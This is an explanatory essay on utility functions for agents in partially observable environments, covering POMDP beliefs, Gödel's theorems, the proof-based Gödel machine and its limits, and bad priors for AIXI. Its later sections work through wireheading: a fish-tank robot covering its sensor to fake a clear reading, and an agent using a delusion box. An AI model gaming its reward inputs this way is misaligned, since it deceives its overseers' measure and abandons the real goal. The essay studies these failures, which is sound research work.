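# Utility functions for agents in partially observable environments, and the cases where no improvement can be proven

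## Agents with hidden surroundings, and what a formal proof can settle

An agent is a program that outputs actions, and its environment is whatever returns inputs in response. A utility function is the formal rule that gives the number the agent is meant to maximise. This rule is harder to write when the inputs reveal only part of the environment, because the number may then depend on things the agent never observes. The difficulty is greatest for a small family of theoretical agents that change their own behaviour only after formally proving that the change raises utility on average. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the main example in detail, a self-rewriting program called the Gödel machine. Such an agent can miss a change that would improve it, because no proof of the improvement exists. Explaining how this happens takes some theory of planning under uncertainty and some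 mathematical logic.

### Two rooms that look alike

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe the standard model of how an agent interacts with its environment in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that learn by trial and error. On each step, the agent receives an input that gives some indication of the environment's current state, then chooses an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's job is to maximize its total reward over the long run. For most of the survey, they assume that the input gives the exact state, as it does for a program playing noughts and crosses, where the state is just the grid and the program can see all of it.

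Most environments are partially observable, meaning that the agent's current input does not determine the environment's full state. For example, a robot low on battery might have rolled into one of two rooms. Both have grey walls, a door on the left and a door on the right, so they look the same to its camera. The charger is behind the left door in room A and behind the right door in room B. Even a sharper picture would not show the robot which door to take.

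Roboticists call it perceptual aliasing when places that look the same to the sensors require different actions. *Perseus* (2011), a paper on a planning algorithm, counts noise as a separate cause of partial observability, since noise can make the same state produce different readings on different occasions.

An agent that ignores all this and maps each input straight to an action can do very badly. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot going from an office to a printer, which may end up in either of two places that look like "hall" but need different moves. Under any fixed rule such as "in a hall, go east", the robot takes infinitely many steps on average, because it can get stuck in a hall forever. Choosing at random with the right odds does better, and the best such rule sends the robot east with probability $2-\sqrt{2}$, about 0.6, and west otherwise. But they conclude that an agent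 needs memory to act really well across a wide range of environments.

### History, belief and expected utility

An agent can remember at most its history, the sequence of actions and inputs so far. Some theorists base their whole framework on this history. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), for example, defines policies and environments without any hidden state. A policy assigns probabilities to the next action given the history, and an environment assigns probabilities to the next input given the history and the latest action.

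Planning research usually keeps the hidden state and condenses the history into a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the environment might be in. The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. As Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, define it, a POMDP lists the possible states, actions and observations, a starting belief $b_0$, and a reward for each action in each state. It also fixes two sets of probabilities: $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $O(z \mid s')$, the chance of observation $z$ in state $s'$. (A discount factor, which shrinks later rewards, completes the list.) After each action and observation the agent revises its belief $b$ by the rule

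$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(z \mid s')\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s),$$

and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The sum works out where the action probably led. The factor in front of it then favours the states in which the new observation was likely.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds between the rooms and stays put to listen. The charger hums, and the microphone picks up the hum 70 per cent of the time in room A and 30 per cent of the time in room B. It picks up a hum. Room A gets weight 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and room B gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which rescale to a belief of 0.7 and 0.3. Let the charger be worth a reward of 10 and the wrong door nothing. Expected utility is the average of utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

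left door: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7  
right door: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3

So the robot should go left, although it will be wrong three times in ten. If it listens again and hears a second hum, independent of the first, the probability it assigns to room A rises to about 0.84 and the left door is worth about 8.4. Its current input is still the same picture and the same hum, so only its history accounts for the change.

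An agent receives many rewards over its lifetime, and someone has to decide how to combine them. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a small environment with three routes, where this decision determines which route is best. If the agent counts only the next five steps, the first route is best. If it counts all future steps but multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay, the second is narrowly best. If it maximises its long-run average reward, the third is best. A claim that one program is better than another is therefore meaningful only once the utility function is fixed, and any proof of the claim is about that particular function.

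The robot's calculation also assumed the figures of 70 and 30 per cent. An agent that has to *prove* things about its prospects must derive such figures, or at least bounds on them, from its axioms.

### What counts as a proof

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules of inference, which are used to derive new statements from old ones. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of statements in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. For instance, "Y" follows from "X" and "if X then Y". Checking a proof doesn't require understanding what the lines mean. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*,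 estimates that a student who did well in a compilers course could write the checking program in a few weeks.

A program can search for a proof by generating every possible string of text, shortest first, and running a proof checker on each one. The search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever, and the failures so far never establish that the next string will fail too. The provable statements therefore form a computably enumerable set, meaning that some program can list the members one by one but may never determine that something is not a member. An agent that waits for a proof before acting may therefore wait forever.

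A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so an agent that relied on one could "prove" that any change to its code was an improvement. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can have a false axiom. An agent using such a system might act on a false prediction that it had correctly proved from the system's axioms.

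### The halting problem and Gödel's two theorems

The halting problem is to write a program that decides whether any given program, run on any given input, eventually stops. No such program exists. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual argument. If there were such a program, we could use it to build another program, $q$, which takes a program $p$, determines whether $p$ halts when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. But then $q$ would halt on its own text if and only if it did not.

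Textbooks tend to credit Alan Turing's 1936 paper with proving that the halting problem is undecidable, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in it. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing did prove that no program can decide whether a given program will ever print a given symbol. Because that problem is equivalent, Hamkins and Nenu give him qualified credit.

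The result shows that no single method works for all programs, though for many programs it is obvious whether they halt. It also limits what can be proven. Suppose a sound formal system A could prove, for every program and input, either that the program halts or that it does not. Then the blind search described above would solve the halting problem, because it would always find one of the two proofs. Since nothing solves the halting problem, there must be a program and an input for which A proves neither. Logicians call a statement that a system can neither prove nor refute *independent* of that system.

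If A cannot prove whether a program halts, then the program runs forever. A program that halts does so after a finite number of steps, and any reasonably strong system can prove that it halts by going through those steps.

Kurt Gödel had proved incompleteness by a different route in 1931. His first theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has independent statements. This requires less than soundness. The proof also provides an example, which in Fenner's retelling concerns a program, $P_0$, that reads a program $P$, searches for a proof in A that $P$ never halts when run on its own text, and halts if it finds one. If $P_0$ halted when run on itself, A would contain a proof that it does not halt and, by going through the steps, a proof that it does. So if A is consistent, $P_0$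 runs forever on its own text and A has no proof of this. The example also shows that a consistent system can be unsound, because adding the axiom "$P_0$ halts when run on $P_0$" to a consistent A keeps the system consistent even though the axiom is false.

A statement is independent only relative to a particular system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a common misunderstanding that Gödel found truths that cannot be proved in any system. One can always add an independent statement as an axiom, which makes it trivially provable, though the stronger system will have independent statements of its own. Some independent statements are ordinary mathematics, such as Goodstein's theorem that number sequences of a certain kind always reach zero. It cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, but mathematicians have proved it by stronger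 means. Some very weak theories settle every statement in their language, including the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication and the elementary theory of the real numbers. An agent that could describe its world entirely in such a theory would avoid incompleteness, but one that has to reason about what arbitrary programs will do, including its own successors, needs a stronger system that has independent statements.

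Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The logic course notes *The Unprovability of Consistency* observe that such a proof would reassure nobody anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. The more damaging consequence is that no weaker system can prove that system's consistency either. Standard set theory, ZFC, is strong enough for most of mathematics but cannot prove itself consistent, so the weaker theories inside it cannot prove ZFC consistent either. An agent that reasons in a system A must therefore assume A's consistency or rely on a stronger system whose consistency is open to the same doubt.

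### An agent that waits for proof

The Gödel machine joins these two bodies of theory. It operates in an environment it may observe only partly, and its utility function is typically an expected sum of future rewards. One part of its initial software interacts with the environment using any method the designer chooses. The other part searches for a replacement program together with a proof, in a formal system built into the machine, that running the replacement now has higher utility than leaving the code alone. The code stays unchanged until the search succeeds, when the replacement takes over and may overwrite almost anything, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove to be one. He adds that one can construct "pathological examples of environments and utility functions" for which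 the machine never proves that any replacement is better. In support he cites Gödel, general results on undecidability, and Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, which concerns functions that have no fastest program. He does not give a specific example of such an environment or utility function.

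## Utility given a machine state, an environment state and a set of distributions

Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, gives the Gödel machine's typical utility function as equation 1:

$$u(s, Env) \;=\; E_\mu\!\left[\,\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Utility is the total reward the machine can expect from the present cycle to the end of its life, given its own state $s$ and its environment's state $Env$. The formula can be hard to apply because the machine may be unable to observe $Env$, and the probability distribution $\mu$ used to calculate the expectation may be unknown.

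### The symbols

The hardware has a single life, which runs in cycles numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on up to $T$. The machine state $s$ is a string of bits holding everything in storage, including the software, the latest input, the latest output and a clock. $Env$ is the state of everything outside. It belongs to a set that Schmidhuber leaves open, because it depends on the problem. A transition function $F$, built into the hardware, takes the two states at one cycle and gives the machine's state at the next:

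$$s(t) = F\big(s(t-1),\, Env(t-1)\big).$$

The machine receives inputs through the second argument. The environment has no matching function, and its next state may depend on the machine's outputs and on chance. If the hardware is deterministic, all the randomness in equation 1 comes from the environment.

The reward $r(\tau)$ is an input, so it is part of $s$. Schmidhuber gives an example axiom in which the 17th and 18th bits of $s$ can change only through external inputs, and the total reward increases by 3 whenever both are 1. Other axioms can subtract reward for each instruction the machine executes or each movement of a robot arm. A replacement program cannot overwrite the clock or the input, so it cannot collect reward by setting those bits itself.

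The sum starts at the present cycle, $time$, which the clock in $s$ gives, so $u$ needs no separate argument for it. As the clock advances, fewer cycles remain in the sum, and a rewrite that raises $u$ early on may not raise it later.

Equation 1 has no discount factor, so a reward in the last cycle counts as much as one in the next. This favours long-term investments. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a known life of 100 years that proves it should spend 10 of them building faster hardware. Suppose the machine earns a steady reward with its old hardware but nothing while it builds. Without discounting, the new hardware is worth building if it raises the yearly reward by just over 11 per cent. If each year of delay multiplied a reward by 0.9, the hardware would have to nearly triple the yearly reward.

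The lifetime $T$ may be unknown and may depend on the machine's actions. Schmidhuber's example is a robot that burns at least a litre of gasoline an hour and has to find hidden depots to refuel. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which ends when its tank is empty, when it falls off a cliff, or after 100 years, whichever comes first. The robot's actions therefore affect both the number of terms in the sum and their size.

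The 2009 formula sums reward up to the actual lifetime $T$, which gives expected total reward in the usual sense. In earlier versions, Schmidhuber stopped the sum at the *expected* lifetime, $E_\mu(T \mid s, Env)$, which can change which option has the higher utility. Suppose a robot at the start of its life earns 1 per cycle while it lives. A safe route gives it exactly 5 cycles, and a risky route gives it 2 or 10 with equal odds. Under the 2009 formula, the risky route is worth (2 + 10)/2 = 6 and the safe one 5. Under the earlier formula, the sum for the risky route stops at its expected lifetime of 6 cycles, so the robot collects 2 or 6. The risky route is then worth 4 on average, less than the safe route's 5.

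*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the Gödel machine with the same $s(t)$, $Env(t)$ and $F$ to match it to the paper's own self-improving program. The axioms and the utility function are read-only data in that program, but Schmidhuber's machine may replace even its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standard.

### An argument the agent cannot observe

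Someone who can see the whole environment can use Equation 1 to calculate the value of the future. For the robot in the two identical rooms, going through the left door is worth 10 if $Env$ is room A and 0 if it is room B, but the robot does not know which value of $Env$ to put in the equation.

The Gödel machine's state2theorem instruction reads a stretch of the machine's state $s$ and adds the contents to the current proof as a theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. The machine has no such instruction for $Env$, so anything it proves about its environment has to come from its inputs and from axioms that connect those inputs to the environment.

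Still, a proof can refer to a quantity without giving its value. If someone drops a coin into a sealed jar, we can prove that the jar now holds more coins than before without knowing how many it held. Similarly, the machine can prove that a switch program has higher utility in the present environment state without knowing that state, provided the inequality holds in every state consistent with the axioms and observations. Schmidhuber also notes that a proof only has to establish which of two utilities is higher, not compute either one. He suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

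The robot's problem is not like the coin jar, because the left door is better in one room and worse in the other. It has to average over the rooms, and to do that with equation 1 we must remove $Env$ from the condition:

$$E_\mu[\text{total reward} \mid s] \;=\; \sum_{Env} P_\mu(Env \mid s)\; u(s, Env).$$

The result depends on what $s$ contains. A robot that has heard two hums but recorded only one must assign probability 0.7 to room A, although its full history would justify about 0.84.

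Schmidhuber never writes out this average, but one of his examples suggests he had something like it in mind. The example is a theorem that a machine might prove about future inputs, roughly of this form: for every $\mu$ in $M$, if certain bits of the state and input have certain values now, then there is a cycle among the next 15,596 at which the input will contain the pattern 011011 with probability above 0.998. That probability is conditional on the machine's state alone and does not involve $Env$.

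### An unknown distribution

The average over hidden states takes its probabilities from $\mu$, which may also be unknown. In the 2005 and 2009 versions, Schmidhuber describes $\mu$ as "some possibly unknown distribution" from a set $M$ of possible distributions, where $M$ reflects whatever is known about how the environment reacts. Elsewhere Schmidhuber calls it "some axiomatized prior distribution". If the axioms specify $\mu$, each program has one expected utility in a given situation. If they specify only $M$, each program has a list of expected utilities, one for each member of $M$, and comparing programs requires a rule for when one list is higher than another.

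Write $u_\mu(\text{new})$ for the utility of running the switch program when the distribution is $\mu$, and $u_\mu(\text{old})$ for the utility of carrying on as before. "Better" could then mean any of the following:

- **Better under every $\mu$:** $u_\mu(\text{new}) > u_\mu(\text{old})$ for each $\mu$ in $M$.
- **Better in the worst case:** the lowest value of $u_\mu(\text{new})$ over $M$ is above the lowest value of $u_\mu(\text{old})$.
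- **Better on average under a prior:** $\sum_\mu w(\mu)\,u_\mu(\text{new}) > \sum_\mu w(\mu)\,u_\mu(\text{old})$, where the prior $w$ gives each distribution a weight and the weights sum to one.

Taken literally, equation 1 leads to the requirement that the new program be better under every $\mu$ in $M$. Suppose $\mu$ names the true distribution in the formal system A, and the only axiom about $\mu$ is that it belongs to $M$. Any proof that the new program is better can then rely only on that axiom, so the same proof works for every other member of $M$. Schmidhuber's theorem about future inputs also begins with "for all $\mu$ in $M$".

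Requiring a program to be better under every $\mu$ in $M$ is a demanding standard. Such a program is also better on average under any prior over $M$, and better in the worst case if $M$ is finite. If $M$ is infinite, the two programs can tie in the worst case. For example, if the new program has utility $2/n$ under the $n$-th distribution and the old one has $1/n$, the new program is always twice as good, but both utilities approach zero as $n$ grows.

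### Left, right or stay

A small example shows how the three meanings differ. An agent can go left, go right or stay put, and then receives a single final reward. It is in one of two environments, which give it identical inputs until that reward arrives, so it cannot use observations or memory to work out which one it is in before choosing. Going left gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, going right gives the reverse, and staying put gives 0.5 in both.

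| Move | First environment | Second environment | Worst case | Average, with weight 0.6 on the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the agent's current code stays put and the switch program goes left. Going left is not better than staying under every $\mu$, because it loses in the second environment, and neither is going right, because it loses in the first. Staying is not better than going left or right under every $\mu$ either, so an agent that switches only to code that is better under every $\mu$ keeps whatever code it started with.

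Staying has a worst-case utility of 0.5, and going left has a worst-case utility of 0. With a prior of 0.6 on the first environment, going left has an expected utility of 0.6 and staying has 0.5, so one line of arithmetic proves that going left is better. An agent that uses worst-case utility and starts out going left would therefore rewrite itself to stay, while an agent that uses this prior and starts out staying would rewrite itself to go left, each with a correct proof that the change was an improvement.

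The prior also determines which way the agent goes. Moving left is better than staying when the first environment's weight is above 0.5, and moving right is better than staying when it is below 0.5. At 0.5, all three moves tie. No prior makes staying the only best move, although it is the only best move when moves are judged by their worst case.

Whether an improvement exists can depend on whether the switch program may act at random. Choosing between left and right with a fair coin toss gives an expected utility of 0.5 in each environment, the same as staying. If staying gave only 0.4, the coin toss would beat it under both distributions, but neither left nor right alone would.

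None of this depends on Gödel's theorems. The claim that left is better in both environments is false, and A can easily refute it. The claim that left is better in the *actual* environment is independent of A, but only because the axioms omit the one fact that would settle it. (Other inequalities are unprovable for deeper reasons.)

One could also describe the example with a single distribution by treating "first or second" as a hidden part of $Env$. The prior over environments then becomes a belief over hidden states, and 0.6 has the same role as 0.7 in the robot example. But unlike a distribution $\mu$, which gives probabilities for the hidden states, a set $M$ gives none for its members, so whoever writes the axioms must either supply those probabilities or do without them.

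### What the axioms may assume about the environment

Schmidhuber lists several kinds of environment axiom. Under the loosest, $M$ contains every distribution whose probabilities a program can compute from the history. It may even contain distributions that are only limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses eventually settle on the right probabilities, but the program may never be able to tell that they have settled. Axioms like these specify $M$ but give its members no weights, so they don't determine which of the three meanings to use.

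A stronger assumption is that the environment is a deterministic computer program drawn from the Speed Prior, a distribution that gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. The Speed Prior then supplies the weights. The gasoline robot uses this assumption, and Schmidhuber notes that it permits a computable strategy for making near-optimal predictions.

The interface may also be Markovian, which means that the current input always identifies the environment's state. This removes the difficulty about $Env$ but not the one about $\mu$, because an agent that sees the whole state may still not know what its actions will do. Finally, the axioms may describe a completely predictable environment. $M$ then has only one member, and all three meanings of "better" coincide.

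Schmidhuber maintains that all such assumptions can be formalised, since otherwise scientists could not write papers about them. He does not require the environment to be computable. He points out that physics textbooks contain proofs about real numbers, written as finite strings of symbols, even though no program can compute most of those numbers. A machine could likewise prove that a strategy maximises utility in an environment it could not simulate.

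### When M contains every computable environment

The loosest axioms, which assume very little, rule out almost every improvement if "better" means better under every $\mu$. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows why. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. The paper proves that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments.

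For any proposed improvement on an old policy, the proof constructs an environment in which the old policy does better. The environment reproduces a history at which the two policies first choose different actions. If the next action is the old policy's choice, the environment gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and otherwise it gives 0. The new policy is therefore not at least as good in every environment. A short program can run the constructed environment, which is a POMDP with finitely many states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the theorem for a narrower class of computable environments.

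For a Gödel machine with such an $M$, a switch program that would ever change an output cannot be better, or even at least as good, under every $\mu$, because the environment in the proof makes it strictly worse. This also holds partway through the machine's life, since that environment can begin by reproducing everything that has happened so far. Only changes that leave every output the same can still be better under every $\mu$, such as a program that does the same things with less computation when the axioms penalize computation. Schmidhuber's faster proof searcher would qualify only if its extra speed never changed the machine's outputs.

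Judging policies by their worst case instead does not help much. The class of all computable environments includes one that Leike and Hutter call hell, where the reward is 0 forever. If rewards cannot be negative, every policy has a worst case of 0, so no policy is strictly better than another. If the machine only had to prove that a change was "at least as good", every change would pass. Penalties for computation would break some of these ties, but only in favour of programs that compute less.

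### Choosing a prior

A prior over $M$ avoids this deadlock because it can give the hostile environments little weight. Hutter had already shown in 2002, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, that the policy with the highest average value under a prior is Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, its average would be higher, which is a contradiction. But when every policy is Pareto optimal, this result gives no reason to prefer the policy chosen with a prior.

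Leike and Hutter also showed that a bad choice of prior can make AIXI follow a very bad policy. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the designer picks a threshold of 0.01. The agent then assigns this environment a probability of about 0.99, so it expects less than 0.01 from any departure. It keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

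An agent that obeys never gets evidence against the threat, because the threatening environment produces the same inputs as the normal ones until the agent disobeys. Leike and Hutter point out that in a partially observable environment, such a prior can keep AIXI in any loop that brings it some reward.

Another construction applies to an agent with a known, finite lifetime. The agent has two possible actions, and a secret key contains one random bit for each cycle of its life. If the bit is 1, the two actions swap their effects in that cycle. Since every key is equally likely, the action that takes effect is random whatever the agent chooses. All policies therefore have exactly the same expected reward under this prior, even though it gives every computable environment some positive weight. When the lifetime is one cycle, this is the choice between left and right at even odds.

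Leike and Hutter consider both priors unnatural. The usual remedy is to give more weight to environments that short programs can compute, but program length depends on the programming language, and an odd enough language can produce either prior. They know of no accepted way to pick out the natural languages. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, which looked for a stationary distribution over universal machines and failed because none exists.

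These results mean that adopting the Speed Prior, or any other prior, is a substantive assumption about the world, though they do not show that a sensible prior is useless. When a Gödel machine uses a prior to prove that a change is an improvement, it proves only that the change is better according to that prior.

### Other things to maximise

Schmidhuber presents equation 1 as a typical utility function, but the designer may choose another. Traditional computing problems fit easily into the framework. For instance, a machine searching for a short round trip through a network might receive its only reward at time $T$, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best route it has found. A machine trying to prove or disprove a conjecture might receive $1/t$ if it finishes at time $t$.

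He also mentions utility functions that favour worst-case performance, or more reward per time interval. The latter can reverse the ranking by total reward in Equation 1. For example, a life of 30 cycles with a total reward of 150 ranks above a life of 10 cycles with a total of 100 under Equation 1, but below it by reward rate, because it averages only 5 per cycle and the shorter life averages 10.

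"Worst case" can mean either the worst distribution in $M$ or the worst outcome that chance could produce. In the left-or-right example, a fair coin toss averages 0.5 under whichever distribution is worse for it, but its worst outcome is 0. Staying guarantees 0.5 in both senses. A worst-case agent is therefore indifferent between tossing the coin and staying if it averages over the coin's outcomes, and prefers to stay if it does not.

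All these functions still score the machine by the reward inputs it receives, but a designer may care about parts of the environment that those inputs do not reflect.

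## Utility defined on percepts, modelled states and beliefs

Suppose a robot looks after a fish tank. Its sensor reads 1 when the water is clear and 0 when it is cloudy, but a white card held over the sensor makes it read 1 either way. The robot can run the filter, cover the sensor and leave the filter off, or stay idle. Working near the water sometimes wets the robot's memory and garbles its program until someone restores it. The table gives the long-run share of cycles in which each of three things is true.

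| Course of action | Reading is 1 | Water is clear | Program is intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the filter | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Cover the sensor | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Stay idle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

A different course of action scores best in each column, so the best choice depends on which column the utility function uses. The tank's owner presumably cares about the middle column, whose values the robot cannot always observe.

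### Rewards that arrive as inputs

Marcus Hutter's AIXI counts the first column, because its reward is part of its input. It maximises the expected value of a discounted sum of rewards. In the form that Kim and Lee use, the return from cycle $t$ onwards is

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the return between 0 and 1 if the rewards are.

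If the reward is the sensor reading, covering the sensor is worth 1 and running the filter is worth 0.8. Discounting can protect the fish only by making the robot too impatient to make the card. If making the card takes $n$ cycles without reward, covering the sensor is worth $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot would spend two cycles on the card (0.81) but not three (0.73). With $\gamma = 0.99$, it would spend up to 22 cycles. Under Schmidhuber's undiscounted $u(s, Env)$, it would spend up to a fifth of its remaining life.

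Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give a general argument. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since it yields a reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

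$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For the fish tank, $\bar r$ is 0.8, so the robot covers the sensor by the time it is about 83 per cent sure that the card works.

Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that the Gödel machine would not prevent this. A new program cannot overwrite the reward bits, but it can cover the sensor that supplies them. A Gödel machine with accurate axioms about the card could prove that covering the sensor has higher utility.

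This behaviour is known as wireheading, after rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, calls it "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward maximiser to do. An agent that has secured the maximum reward can still lose it if the agent is damaged. Ring and Orseau show that in a simplified world where the environment can alter the agent's code, the optimal reward maximiser acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged.

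Some utility functions over inputs avoid this flaw. Ring and Orseau also consider a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It would not keep the sensor covered, because it would learn nothing from a constant reading. An agent rewarded for correct predictions, however, would cover the sensor, because a constant reading is easy to predict.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between tampering with the function that computes rewards and tampering with that function's inputs. Covering the sensor tampers with the inputs. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the reward the agent observes from a true utility function $u^*(s)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment, not of the machine. The agent observes $r = d_s(\check r)$,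 where $\check r$ is the reward before any distortion and $d_s$ is a "self-delusion function" that depends on the state. This function returns 1 for every reward when the card covers the sensor, and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged. The obvious remedy, maximising $u^*$ instead of $r$, is difficult because the agent cannot see $s$.

### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent infer a model of its environment and compute utility from the model's states. Given a history $h$, it first picks the most probable program:

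$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q \; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in $h$ in response to the agent's actions, and $\rho(q)$ is a prior that halves with every extra bit of program length. The chosen program $q_0$ has internal states, and the utility function $u_{q_0}$ scores those. The agent is usually unsure which sequence $z$ of internal states occurred, so it averages over them:

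$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

Suppose $u_{q_0}$ is 1 when the water in the model is clear and 0 otherwise. If the robot runs the filter and gets a reading of 1, the water is clear and the utility is 1. If it covers the sensor and gets the same reading, the utility is 0.1. The robot can tell these cases apart because its history includes the action of covering the sensor. Hibbard stresses that a utility function that ignored actions could not distinguish them. Running the filter is now worth 0.8 and covering the sensor 0.1.

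The robot could also run the filter *and* cover the sensor. The water would be clear just as often, so this utility function would assign the same value with or without the card. An agent has a reason to keep its sensors working only if it can use the information they provide. In one of Hibbard's two examples, a hidden bit keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random, and the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the bit one step ahead. An agent that observes the bit can predict it with certainty on three of every four steps and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 if it overrides its observations. In a fully deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would score just as well if it blinded itself.

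Hibbard proves that an agent that avoids the card won't rewrite its utility function into one that assigns the card high utility, provided that the discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The agent would judge the new function by its present one, as a Gödel machine does.

### Finding the water in the model

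The designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function must contain a description, such as "the water in the tank", that the agent later matches to something in the model. Hibbard accepts that the description may match nothing, or several things, and that the method cannot work when the designer knows nothing about the environment. He expects the method to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what is there.

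The agent also has to learn that the water and the reading are different things. In Hibbard's example with the hidden bit, the agent learns such a distinction by overriding its observation for a step or two, stopping, and finding that the old value has come back. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so an adequate model needs a separate variable for it.

Experiments cannot settle every question about hidden states. For example, two models of the tank can differ only in what the card does to the water. In the hiding model, the card hides the water, which is usually cloudy when the filter is off. In the clearing model, the card makes the water clear, and removing the card instantly returns the water to the state it would have had without it. Both models give the same probabilities for every reading, whatever the robot does, but covering the sensor is worth 0.1 in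 the hiding model and 1 in the clearing model.

Hibbard's rule would choose between them by program length alone. The clearing model looks longer, but in an odd enough programming language it could have a probability of 0.6, and the robot would then adopt it and cover the sensor. If the robot instead averaged over both models, covering the sensor would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, and it would run the filter. If an agent needs proofs and its axioms give the two models no weights, it is stuck, as it was between left and right, and here no future reading will help.

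An agent may also replace its model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches from classical to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense, which would leave its utility function undefined.

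He proposes translating the states of the new model into states of the old one and applying the old utility function to the result. The translation maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. A program searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. The best result from ten runs of the search gave the right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other position 0, as hoped. But if the goal had been the position one step from the right-hand end, the same translation would have given the new fourth position a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large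 models.

A utility function over inputs avoids this problem, because the set of possible inputs doesn't change when the agent's theory of the world does. Its defenders can also cite Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of some reward signal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that formal results of this kind typically assume that the current input identifies the environment's state. They replace AIXI's rewards with utilities over whole histories, which can depend on actions as well as inputs.

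De Blanc is not persuaded by the convenience of rewards. He argues that designers care about changes in the environment, and that any reward signal is only a proxy for these changes, which the agent may try to manipulate. Hibbard adds that using rewards also requires assumptions about the environment, since a designer needs substantial knowledge to be sure that a signal accurately indicates what the agent should do. On the risk of a wrong model, Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

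I find the reply only partly convincing, because the clearing model predicts every reading perfectly and would cause no such accidents.

 Hibbard's answer fits models that predict badly, and here the two models differ only in what they imply about the water.

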